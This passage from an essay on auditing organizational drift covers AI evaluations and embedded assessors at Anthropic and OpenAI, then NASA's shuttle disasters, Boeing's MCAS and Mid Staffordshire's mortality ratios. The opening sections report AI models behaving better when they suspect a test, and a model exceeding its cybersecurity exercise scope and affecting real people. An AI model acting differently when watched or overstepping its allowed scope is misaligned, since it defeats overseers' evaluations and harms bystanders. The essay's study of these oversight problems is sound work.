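A model may also behave better when it suspects a test. Suppose the placement agents suspect a test in 80% of staged cases and choose the lasting job in 95% of those, but choose it in only 30% of the cases they believe are real. The auditor will see them choose the lasting job in 82% of staged cases (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3), nearly three times the rate in real work.

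The size of this effect in actual models is disputed. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training, or the newer models could have detected that they were being tested. The owner of an AI-run firm would want to know which, because only better training would make the agents more trustworthy at work.

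In a review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage, METR (2026) disagreed with the company mainly over how much the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the company's assessment. Anthropic lists this problem among the limitations in its August *Risk Report* (2026) and acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

Sampling real decisions guards against this better than designing more convincing tests. If an organization chose the lasting job in 82% of staged cases but 30% of real ones, the gap alone would give an auditor good reason for alarm. The two methods complement each other, because real files may not show the reason for a choice, and staging a case may change what people choose.

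### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic argues in its August report that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. It claims, among other things, that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misbehaviour. The company had become less confident since February. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" because of the cybersecurity incidents.

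In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of that case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that METR's own methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

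A conclusion that rests on limited capability soon goes out of date, since each new model is likely to be more capable. The doubt about detection also limits how reassuring a favourable verdict should be. Suppose, using invented figures, that METR would judge the risk low at 95% of companies where it is low and at 60% of companies where it is high. A favourable verdict would then lower the chance of high risk only from 20% to about 14%.

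Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither.

METR (2026) also reviewed how well Anthropic's evidence supported its February conclusion that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The reviewers found what this account would call a misstatement: Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". Their larger objection, which correcting the miscount would not have resolved, was that a small survey with loosely framed questions was weak evidence about overall risk. They agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence that had appeared since.

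By November, METR had much wider access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, much like shareholders reading an auditor's opinion.

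### The terms for embedded assessors

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm inside the company before release, and too narrow, because much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testing the model alone would not reveal. An embedded assessor works inside the company for weeks or months and can examine both its unreleased models and these practices.

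Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to such arrangements in late 2026. A Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), sets out Anthropic's terms for METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, including Apollo and the research nonprofit Transluce. Transluce details its agreement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor and company | Staff or length | Access | Publication |
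| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Almost the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis but can require redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, though not because a finding is unfavourable |
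| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought, selected evaluations and many transcripts | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI's other two assessors are METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

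Some of the conditions affect the evidence that a decision audit needs. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. So the public might never learn of an employee's remark that a deadline had overridden a safety concern, although Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Transluce can ask for more access and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. It takes no payment from OpenAI, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its unredacted findings.

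Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to the Anthropic arrangement more fundamentally. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the independence rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to recuse itself, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Both objections are serious, and a regulator with legal powers would resolve the second. But formal independence is not enough. KPMG was subject to auditors' independence rules when it gave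 Wells Fargo clean reports, and it still treated the harm to customers as outside the scope of its audits.

The choice of question also matters at the AI companies. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims, such as a claim that training did not reward subversion. This gives an audit a clear test, but a company can keep an awkward subject out of the audit by choosing its claims carefully. METR's agreement with OpenAI partly avoids this problem by letting METR set its own priorities within the training run it examines. A city hiring an auditor for the placement firm could go further and write the question itself, asking which consideration decided the choice when a quick job and a lasting one were both available.

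## Whether reporting stayed honest at NASA and Boeing as goals drifted

An auditor relies on an organization's own files to learn which consideration decided a choice. If the placement firm began to falsify its files as it drifted, the auditor's job would be harder, but the fraud tests that an honest firm passes could then catch it. The city might therefore be able to rely on those tests, with some delay. So it matters how long an organization can drift before it stops reporting honestly.

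### Whether drift gives people something to hide

One view is that an organization can't drift from its purpose and keep reporting honestly for long. As the gap between its operating goal and its purpose widens, someone inside is bound to notice, and must then either tell the people who are paying or hide it from them. Suppose that in year 3 a council member asks the placement firm's overseer how the firm's clients are doing. The overseer has just learned that most of the new jobs end in January, and has a contract worth $8.0 million a year to protect. An evasive answer would be the first misstatement, and later answers would have to be consistent with it.

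The opposing view is that people hide only what they believe is wrong, and that drift changes their beliefs along with their behaviour. Discussing the normalization of deviance with Davies (1996) in *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan said that deviant behaviour "can become normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation." An overseer who has come to regard a seasonal job as a good placement will answer the council member truthfully.

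The views differ most about organizations that must report their problems to someone who can stop the work. If the first view is right, these reports should become less accurate as drift goes on, whereas if the second is right, they should stay accurate while the words in them change meaning. NASA and Boeing both had to make such reports, and investigators later published many of them because people had died. Hardly anyone searches the files of a programme that drifts without a disaster, so long periods of honest drift may be more common than these cases suggest.

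### The O-rings in the flight readiness reviews

The Space Shuttle lifted off with two solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Each joint between segments had a primary O-ring, a rubber seal about 0.28 inches thick, and a secondary O-ring behind it as a backup. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings. After nearly every flight, ships recovered the boosters from the sea, and engineers opened the joints and measured any damage.

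Managers discussed the damage in flight readiness reviews before later launches. The reviews began with the contractor, moved up through Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, and ended at NASA headquarters about two weeks before launch. After Challenger, an appendix to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, traced the O-rings through these reviews flight by flight. (The Commission is usually called the Rogers Commission, after its chairman, William Rogers.)

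| Flight | Deepest erosion of a primary O-ring | Treatment in later reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STS-2, November 1981 | 0.053 inches | No discussion before the next flight |
| 41-B, February 1984 | 0.040 inches | First mention of "acceptable" erosion, March 1984 |
| 41-D, August 1984 | 0.046 inches, with the first soot behind a primary ring | "Allowable" erosion, September 1984 |
| 51-C, January 1985 | 0.038 inches, with heat damage to a secondary ring | "Acceptable risk", February 1985 |
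| 51-B, April 1985 | 0.171 inches, with erosion of a secondary ring | Problem presented as "closed", July 1985 |
| 51-I, August 1985 | 0.064 inches | "Within experience base", September 1985 |
| 61-B, November 1985 | 0.039 inches | "No 61-B flight anomalies", December 1985 |

The seal erosion on STS-2 was the deepest that engineers found in a field joint before the Challenger accident, in which a joint of that type failed. The next flight's reviews covered other anomalies but omitted this one. Drift can't explain the omission, because the shuttle had flown only twice and people had had little time to get used to damaged seals.

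Erosion became acceptable in March 1984 because Thiokol calculated that it could be at most 0.090 inches deep, and a test ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed at about three times the motor's pressure. The margin was 0.005 inches, or about 6%. The charts that headquarters saw that month gave both figures, so anyone in the room could have asked whether 6% was enough.

Thirteen months later, a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches of its primary ring, nearly twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, later testified that the maximum applied only to a ring that sealed, and this one never had. By the autumn, reviewers were comparing erosion with the "experience base", meaning the damage earlier flights had survived, instead of a calculated limit. This standard loosens whenever a flight survives worse damage, so after April 1985 erosion of 0.064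 inches was unremarkable.

On 2 December 1985, participants in one of the lower-level reviews were told that both nozzle joints had eroded on flight 61-B. Nine days later, officials at headquarters were told that the flight had produced no anomalies. The second statement is true only if "anomaly" no longer includes erosion of a seal that hot gas was never supposed to reach. This is close to what the second view predicts, except that officials at headquarters may not have known that the word's meaning had changed.

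According to the appendix, engineers found erosion in these joints after 11 flights in time for a later headquarters review before Challenger. The first such review after each discovery mentioned the damage in six cases and omitted it in five. Four of the five omissions came before August 1985, when Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a briefing that listed all the earlier erosion. The fifth, flight 61-B, seems to be the only case that headquarters never heard about in either a review or the briefing.

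### The launch constraint and the closed problem

The July 1985 reviews left out a more serious matter, the launch constraint that Marshall placed on later flights when engineers discovered that a primary ring had failed to seal on flight 51-B. This formal restriction required managers to resolve the problem, or justify flying anyway, before each launch. In its chapter *An Accident Rooted in History*, the Rogers Commission reports that Mulloy imposed the constraint himself and then waived it for six flights in a row. NASA's rules required him or his colleagues to report launch constraints to the programme manager in Houston. The Commission found no mention of the constraint or the waivers in any readiness briefing.

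Arnold Aldrich, who became programme manager that August, later recalled the reviews as thorough. He thought he was among the best-informed people in the programme, but he didn't know about the constraint. He also remembered intense work pressure, as the shuttle team was preparing about 12 launches a year and planning to reach 16 by the end of 1986.

Leaving out the constraint was a misstatement, whatever Mulloy's reasons, because the reporting rules required it to be included. A fairly simple test for misstatements, comparing Marshall's list of open problems with the charts for the next flight, could have found it. An inspector could also have found that briefings in February 1985 still called the secondary ring redundant, although in December 1982 Marshall had stopped classifying the field joint as having a reliable backup seal.

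Finding these errors might not have stopped the flights. At the August briefing, headquarters saw the history of damage and a warning that the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint was "most critical". It also saw the conclusion that flying was safe if the joints passed a leak test at higher pressure. NASA kept flying, though the Rogers Commission later judged the briefing detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight. If Mulloy had reported the constraint correctly, headquarters might have approved his waivers.

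The nearest thing to a false record came in December. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, said Marshall's director of engineering wanted to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Russell wrote a memo with 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem, although Thiokol was still looking for a repair. He told Rogers he did so "because I was asked to do it."

Marshall recorded Thiokol's request to close the problem on 18 December and marked it closed on 23 January, five days before the Challenger launch. Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request and that the people running the tracking system had closed the problem by mistake. He said this mistake was why the constraint did not come up in Challenger's readiness review. But headquarters held its review on 15 January, eight days before Marshall marked the problem closed, so only the December entry could have misled anyone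 there.

The wish for a shorter list of old problems looks like the displacement of goals that Merton described among clerks. NASA kept the list so that engineers would fix the problems, but by December someone at Marshall was trying to shorten the list itself. Drift did produce a false record here, but it was an untidy administrative one, and Russell explained it openly when asked.

### The night before Challenger

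On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F at the launch pad at launch time. The coldest flight so far had been 51-C, with its O-rings at 53°F. That evening 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a teleconference, and Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F.

Testimony in the Rogers Commission's chapter *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* shows how Thiokol reversed its recommendation against launching. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy disputed the evidence and apparently asked whether Thiokol expected NASA to wait until April. Thiokol's team left the call for about 30 minutes. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they felt nobody was listening. A senior vice president, Jerry Mason, then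 told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching.

Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show Marshall that the boosters were ready, but that night it was trying to prove that they would fail, and it couldn't. When a Marshall manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke.

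Mulloy telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night. They discussed rough seas that might keep ships from recovering the boosters, but Mulloy did not mention the O-ring argument. He testified that Marshall had settled the matter at its own level and that no launch rule required him to pass it on. At five the next morning, Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard that some people at Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone now agreed. Lucas testified that he would have objected to the launch if he had known how strongly the engineers opposed it.

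All the information needed for a better argument was already in NASA's files. Managers had looked at the temperatures of flights with damaged field joints and saw no pattern, since damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F. They left out the undamaged flights. By the Rogers Commission's count, the field joints suffered damage on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage is:

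(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003

That is about 1 in 300. The true figure is less impressive, because it's easy to choose a revealing cutoff after an accident. It would still have been far better evidence than anyone presented that night, and someone only had to read truthful records with the right question in mind to find it.

### Vaughan against the Rogers Commission

The Rogers Commission concluded that NASA "minimized" the joint problems in management briefings and reports. It quoted one of its members, Richard Feynman, who called the decisions a kind of Russian roulette in which each safe flight became a reason to lower the standard for the next.

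Vaughan studied corporate misconduct, and she began her research thinking she had found a good example, with managers breaking safety rules to keep to a schedule. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* describes how she closely studied the three most controversial alleged violations in the Commission's report and found that all three complied with NASA's rules. In video recordings of the hearings, for example, commissioners took a "waiver" to mean recklessly setting a requirement aside, but at NASA it was a formal procedure with its own paperwork. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan describes how discovering her own mistakes led her to find mistakes in the documentary record.

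Vaughan argues that engineers and managers together came to believe that the joints were an acceptable risk. In a chapter of *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (NASA, 2006), she explains why they missed the danger. A flight with joint damage was often followed by one without, so the last repair seemed to have worked. The worst damage came in circumstances that looked too unusual to recur. Milder damage became so frequent that people thought the joint was behaving as they had predicted. Top managers depended on the engineers for their analysis, and received the conclusion without most of the doubts. Vaughan calls this last effect structural secrecy, which can happen without anyone deliberately hiding information.

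The charts from March 1984 support Vaughan, since they state the damage, the predicted maximum and the thin margin. In January 1985 Mulloy also sent an urgent message ordering a review of every case of erosion for the next flight, which a manager who wanted to bury the problem is unlikely to have done. The best evidence may be Boisjoly's memo of 31 July 1985, in which he warned of a catastrophe. He wrote that the previous position, to "fly without fear of failure" while looking for a solution, had been mistakenly accepted. So even Boisjoly, the engineer who fought hardest against the launch, thought his colleagues had believed until then that it was safe to fly.

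The Commission's case is stronger for 1985. In February, an 18-page analysis of the coldest flight warned that low temperatures made leaks more likely, but headquarters received only a single chart that did not mention temperature. In July, headquarters learned about the failed ring on flight 51-B, but not that the erosion was more than twice the latest model's maximum of 0.070 inches. The missing launch constraint and the unreported teleconference came later.

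The Commission's documents aren't entirely consistent. Its main report states that the damage on flight 61-A went unmentioned at the next headquarters review, but its appendix quotes a line about nozzle erosion from that review. Headquarters therefore heard about the erosion but not about the hot gas that had leaked past the primary rings in two field joints, which would have worried it most.

Later in 1986, the House Committee on Science and Technology agreed in its *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* that Marshall should have reported the teleconference, and found that Marshall's shuttle projects director may have violated NASA policy by not doing so. But the committee argued that information about the joints had reached every level of management, and that the fundamental problem was years of poor technical decisions. It also thought NASA circulated so much information that recipients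 struggled to pick out what mattered. It admitted that Congress had helped create the pressure for 24 flights a year.

Vaughan is probably right about what people at NASA believed, and the House committee's finding about widely available information supports her. Even so, some reports may not have been faithful. If Mulloy left out the constraint because he sincerely thought the risk was acceptable, he still omitted something the rules required. Normalization can cause misstatements because people stop reporting things they no longer consider worth mentioning. Investigators could detect this by checking for missing items, but probably not by looking for intent to deceive.

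Some deception did follow the accident. Allan McDonald, who had been Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, wrote a book accusing some people at NASA and Thiokol of being untruthful afterwards. His account fits both views quite well. People had little reason to lie about the joint while it seemed acceptable, but they had a strong reason once seven people had died.

### Columbia's foam

Columbia is a purer case of honest drift. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's external tank about 82 seconds after liftoff and struck the left wing. Sixteen days later, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people aboard.

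NASA's design specifications didn't allow foam to hit the shuttle, but it had done so since the first flight in 1981. The designers had expected the forces of launch and flight to cause some damage to the heat-resistant tiles and had budgeted for replacing them, so managers treated foam damage as a maintenance job from the start. For more than 20 years, NASA inspected and recorded the damage, repaired the tiles and flew again. In her chapter in the NASA volume, Vaughan notes that worried engineers left a trail of memos about the O-rings before Challenger, but there was no such trail about the foam before Columbia.

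NASA had a warning in October 2002, when a large piece of foam from the same part of the tank dented a booster on another flight. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report, managers assigned an investigation but didn't classify the event as an in-flight anomaly, a label that would have required them to deal with it before flying again. They discussed it at the next readiness review and declared the tank safe to fly. The investigation was unfinished when Columbia lifted off. An inspector checking for false statements would have found that managers described the foam accurately, even though their argument for ignoring it was poor.

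Schedule pressure helps explain why managers accepted the argument. NASA had promised to launch a major section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and the board found that this date influenced decisions throughout the programme. A serious foam investigation could have delayed several flights. During Columbia's mission, managers seemed more concerned about how the strike would affect later launches than about the crew in orbit.

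Nobody hid the foam strike on Columbia's wing. Video of it circulated widely within NASA, and engineers had 16 days to discuss it, compared with a few hours on the night before the Challenger launch. They asked for satellite images of the wing. Managers turned them down, partly because the requests hadn't gone through the proper channels. Managers also wanted proof that the damage was dangerous, and the images were the most likely source of that proof. As before the Challenger launch, engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe, although the usual rule was for managers to show that it was safe.

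The board concluded that the two accidents had similar organizational causes at NASA, including budget pressure, weak safety offices and a habit of treating past success as evidence of safety. This doesn't independently confirm Vaughan's theory, because the board consulted her, hired her as a researcher and had her write a chapter of its report, as she recounts in *NASA Revisited*. But the dates of the foam strikes and the decisions to keep flying don't depend on her interpretation, and they are enough to show that a programme can drift for two decades without falsifying its account of a problem.

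### An authority that doesn't own the schedule

The Columbia board's main remedy for this was an independent technical engineering authority. It would set the shuttle's technical requirements, decide on every request to waive them, and determine what counted as an anomaly. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

In 1985, Mulloy was responsible for having the boosters ready to fly, and he also imposed the O-ring constraint and approved the waivers. Under the board's proposal, someone who gained nothing from an on-time launch would have had to approve each waiver, and could also have refused to let "experience base" replace the original requirement that hot gas stay away from the rings.

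NASA had tried something similar after the Rogers Commission called for a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but each centre kept its own safety organization under its own director, and these organizations depended for money on the programmes they were supposed to check. According to Vaughan, NASA added safety staff at first, then cut them as budgets tightened, while new commitments to the space station brought back schedule pressure. An authority's independence therefore depends on its funding, and the people who control that funding may be part of the reason an organization drifts.

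It would also need reliable information. Neither Aldrich nor the head of shuttle flights at headquarters knew about the launch constraint, and an independent engineer wouldn't have known either if Marshall had kept failing to report it. The proposal works best with a check for omissions, such as giving the authority direct access to the list of open problems.

### What Boeing told regulators about MCAS

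At Boeing, reporting did fail. The company launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). The software could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot command, and it relied on a single sensor at a time. False sensor readings triggered MCAS before both fatal crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019.

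The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its investigation, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, in September 2020. It found that, for commercial reasons, Boeing had put great weight on letting pilots who already flew the 737 fly the MAX without simulator training, which costs airlines time and money. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off the price of each aircraft if the FAA required such training.

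Several facts that Boeing withheld would have made simulator training more likely. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that a pilot would react within four seconds. The committee found that Boeing never gave the FAA this result. In 2013, employees discussed describing MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, because presenting it as a new function might lead to more certification work and training.

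In 2016, Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it could push the nose down much further and operate at lower speeds. Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Later that year, he noticed in a simulator that MCAS operated at low speeds and told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)." He didn't correct the mistake. In July 2017, the FAA group that decides on pilot training published a report that didn't mention MCAS and required only a short computer-based course.

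The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving this group. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived it, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines, in return for deferred prosecution. According to the agreement, other Boeing employees had told a different part of the FAA about the redesign, and senior managers had not helped with the deception. The conspiracy was therefore narrower than some accounts of the MAX imply.

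Nobody has gone to prison over it. A Texas jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in March 2022. In 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal that December. In May 2025 the department and Boeing reached another agreement, worth about $1.1 billion in penalties, compensation and safety spending. In November the judge dismissed the charge despite objections from victims' families.

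### Whether drift came before the deception

By 2011, Boeing already wanted to avoid simulator training. It then withheld the test result from 2012 and deceived the training group in 2016 and 2017. The commercial aim preceded the concealment, which supports the view that drift eventually gives people something to hide.

Boeing's case was only partly drift, however. Its leaders openly chose to avoid simulator training, and airlines liked the idea. But they don't seem to have decided that saving on training mattered more than learning whether pilots could handle MCAS. That priority emerged from a series of smaller choices about names, manuals and test results, much as the Tennessee Valley Authority's choice of local partners slowly changed whose interests it served.

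NASA and Boeing differed in who received the reports. At NASA, headquarters wanted to keep flying almost as much as Marshall did, so engineers could describe damage frankly and have their superiors accept it. Boeing reported to the FAA's training group, which had no stake in Southwest's discount. Boeing's employees had reason to think a frank description of MCAS would cost the company money, and some said so in writing. Reporting may therefore stay honest for longer when the people reading the reports have drifted too. Three programmes are far too few to establish this, but it would explain why NASA reported foam for two decades while Boeing started withholding information within a year or so.

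In September 2022, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered Boeing to pay $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, $1 million for misleading investors after the crashes. Neither admitted or denied the findings. A month after the first crash, Boeing said the MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies." According to the SEC, the company had already decided internally that MCAS was a safety problem and had begun to redesign it.

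### Whether a financial test would have caught it

None of the falsehoods or omissions were in Boeing's financial statements. The aircraft orders were real, and airlines paid for the planes they received. Boeing's revenue grew by about 8% in 2018, to $101 billion. If its other ratios had stayed constant, that growth would have given it an M-score of about −2.41, well below the −1.78 at which Beneish's model flags a company. A more suspicious auditor might have asked whether Boeing had set aside enough money for possible problems with the MAX, but would have had little reason to ask without knowing about the simulator test.

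Boeing's accounts did eventually reflect the cost of MCAS. In July 2019, four months after regulators around the world grounded the MAX, Boeing announced an after-tax charge of $4.9 billion to compensate its customers. By then, investors already knew from the crashes that the aircraft had a serious defect.

A misstatement test of what Boeing told regulators could have worked much earlier. Someone with access to the company's engineering files could have compared the 2016 redesign of MCAS with the description the training group was using. Regardless of anyone's motive, the two had differed for more than two years before the first crash.

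Boeing already had people who were supposed to do something like this. The House committee found that four employees who did certification work for the FAA knew about the ten-second test and didn't report it. In a 2016 survey of employees who did this work, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

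## Whether outcomes can be measured well enough, in hospitals and microcredit

Someone with Boeing's engineering files could have shown that its description of MCAS was false. When an organization's descriptions are all true, an outsider has to measure its results instead, and measure them well enough to tell poor work from bad luck. Researchers have studied the outcomes of hospitals and microcredit for decades, and they still disagree about what they can conclude from the figures.

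### Mid Staffordshire's finances and its patients

Mid Staffordshire was a small public trust that ran National Health Service (NHS) hospitals in the English Midlands. In 2006–07 it set out to save £10 million, about 8% of its turnover, while applying for foundation status, which would give it more independence. It cut more than 150 posts, many of them in nursing, although its staffing was already low. The plan worked, and the trust declared a surplus. According to the Health Foundation's *'The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry' final report*, it satisfied the regional health authority, the Department of Health and the financial regulator, Monitor, and won foundation status shortly before an investigation into its care began.

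The Healthcare Commission's *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009) describes what those checks missed. Receptionists with no clinical training assessed patients arriving at the emergency department. Nurses on the emergency assessment unit didn't know how to read the heart monitors, which staff sometimes turned off. Patients with a broken hip could wait from Friday until Monday or Tuesday for surgery, going without food or drink for many hours each day.

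The trust's board said that patient safety was its top priority. The Commission inferred from the board's decisions that its real priority, or operating goal, was foundation status, since the board had a surplus and knew about the clinical problems but did not replace the nurses. The board chose the savings deliberately, but it doesn't seem to have decided that care should get worse, and it never properly assessed what losing the staff would do.

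Mortality figures had pointed to trouble for years. Emergency patients at the trust had been dying more often than expected since April 2003. In April 2007 Dr Foster, a company that compares hospitals, published a mortality ratio of 127 for the trust, where 100 is the expected level. The Commission eventually received 11 alerts about high mortality there, more than for any trust before. Deaths were high among emergency patients but not among those admitted for planned treatment, which suggested that the problem lay in the care of emergency patients.

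After the Commission announced its investigation, 103 patients and relatives got in touch, and 99 of them had criticisms. People with a grievance are the most likely to call, so these responses are weak evidence about the average patient. But the trust had already scored in the worst fifth on 39 of 62 questions in a 2007 national survey of inpatients, compared with about 12 for a typical trust. Robert Francis, the barrister who later led two inquiries into the trust, concluded in *Report of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry* (2013) that the truth came out partly through the mortality figures but mainly through the persistent complaints of a determined group of patients and their families.

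### The trust's wrong assurances

Mid Staffordshire had drifted, but it was not entirely honest. It told the Healthcare Commission that faulty data explained the mortality alerts, but gave too little detail to support this. It also said that its own staff had reviewed the case notes of patients who died. The Commission found that these reviews were not objective or thorough enough, and that the reviewers had missed poor care they should have spotted in the notes. The regional health authority had accepted the trust's word that it was looking into the deaths properly. The trust also never publicly acknowledged its 2006 outbreak of the infection *Clostridium difficile*.

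Other reports were accurate but useless. Complaints about unanswered call bells and soiled beds reached the board under headings such as "communication" or "quality of care". The local body that paid for the trust's services concentrated on patient numbers and costs, which didn't show what was happening on the wards.

### How a mortality ratio works

The standardized mortality ratio compares the number of patients who died with the number who would have died if the hospital had matched the national pattern:

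mortality ratio = observed deaths ÷ expected deaths × 100

Analysts estimate the expected number of deaths from the patients' ages, conditions and other recorded details. For example, if 12% of similar pneumonia patients die nationally, 200 such patients add 24 expected deaths.

Suppose a hospital has 100 expected deaths and 127 observed ones, for a ratio of 127. Even if its care is exactly average, the count will vary from year to year by chance, with a standard deviation of roughly the square root of the expected number:

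√100 = 10

An average hospital's death count should fall within two standard deviations of 100, or between 80 and 120, about 95% of the time. This hospital's count of 127 is outside that range. An average hospital would have 127 or more deaths about 1 time in 200.

England has roughly 150 acute hospital trusts. If all of them were average and of this size, nearly one a year would reach 127 by chance, so a ratio that high is not conclusive. The ratio varies less by chance at bigger hospitals. With 400 expected deaths, the chance range is about 40 deaths either way, or 10 points on the ratio.

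Luck is not a plausible explanation for Mid Staffordshire's ratio for adult emergency patients, which stayed between 127 and 145 for three years in a row. The odds of three such years by chance at the invented hospital would be about 1 in 7 million. But a mistake in the expected number of deaths could also recur every year. Suppose clerks often fail to record that patients also have diabetes or heart disease, so the calculation gives 100 expected deaths when it should give 120. A reported ratio of 127 should then be about 106, which is unremarkable.

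This was essentially the trust's defence, and it had some basis, since the trust's records had been poor until 2007. The trust's mistake was to treat a possible explanation as an established one. *Data blindness* (Whitfield, 2009) describes a trust that became preoccupied with arguments about coding while almost wilfully ignoring what patients were telling it.

### The case against mortality ratios

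Richard Lilford and Peter Pronovost, who study the quality of health care, argued in the BMJ in 2010 that judging hospitals by their death rates was a bad idea. Most people who die in hospital would have died even with excellent care, so differences in quality have very little effect on a hospital's death rate. Differences between patients that statistical adjustment misses can have a much larger effect.

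In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015) had trained doctors read the records of 100 deaths at each of 34 English trusts and judge whether each death had at least a 50% chance of being avoidable. Only 3.6% met that standard. Trusts with higher mortality ratios had a slightly higher share of avoidable deaths, about 0.3 percentage points more for each standard deviation in the ratio, but the difference could have been due to chance.

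At a hospital with 100 expected deaths, an avoidable share of 3.6% is fewer than four deaths. If worse care doubled that number, the hospital's ratio would rise to about 104, well inside the chance range. A rise of that size would reach the edge of the range only at a hospital with at least 3,100 or so expected deaths. For poor care alone to produce a ratio of 127, avoidable deaths would have to be more than eight times the usual number.

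The same arithmetic gives reason to distrust claims about how many deaths a bad hospital has caused. Full Fact's *First, do no harm* (2013) referred to failings that resulted in "up to 1200 deaths" at Mid Staffordshire. Estimates like this come from subtracting expected deaths from observed deaths, and the difference reflects chance and coding errors as well as neglect.

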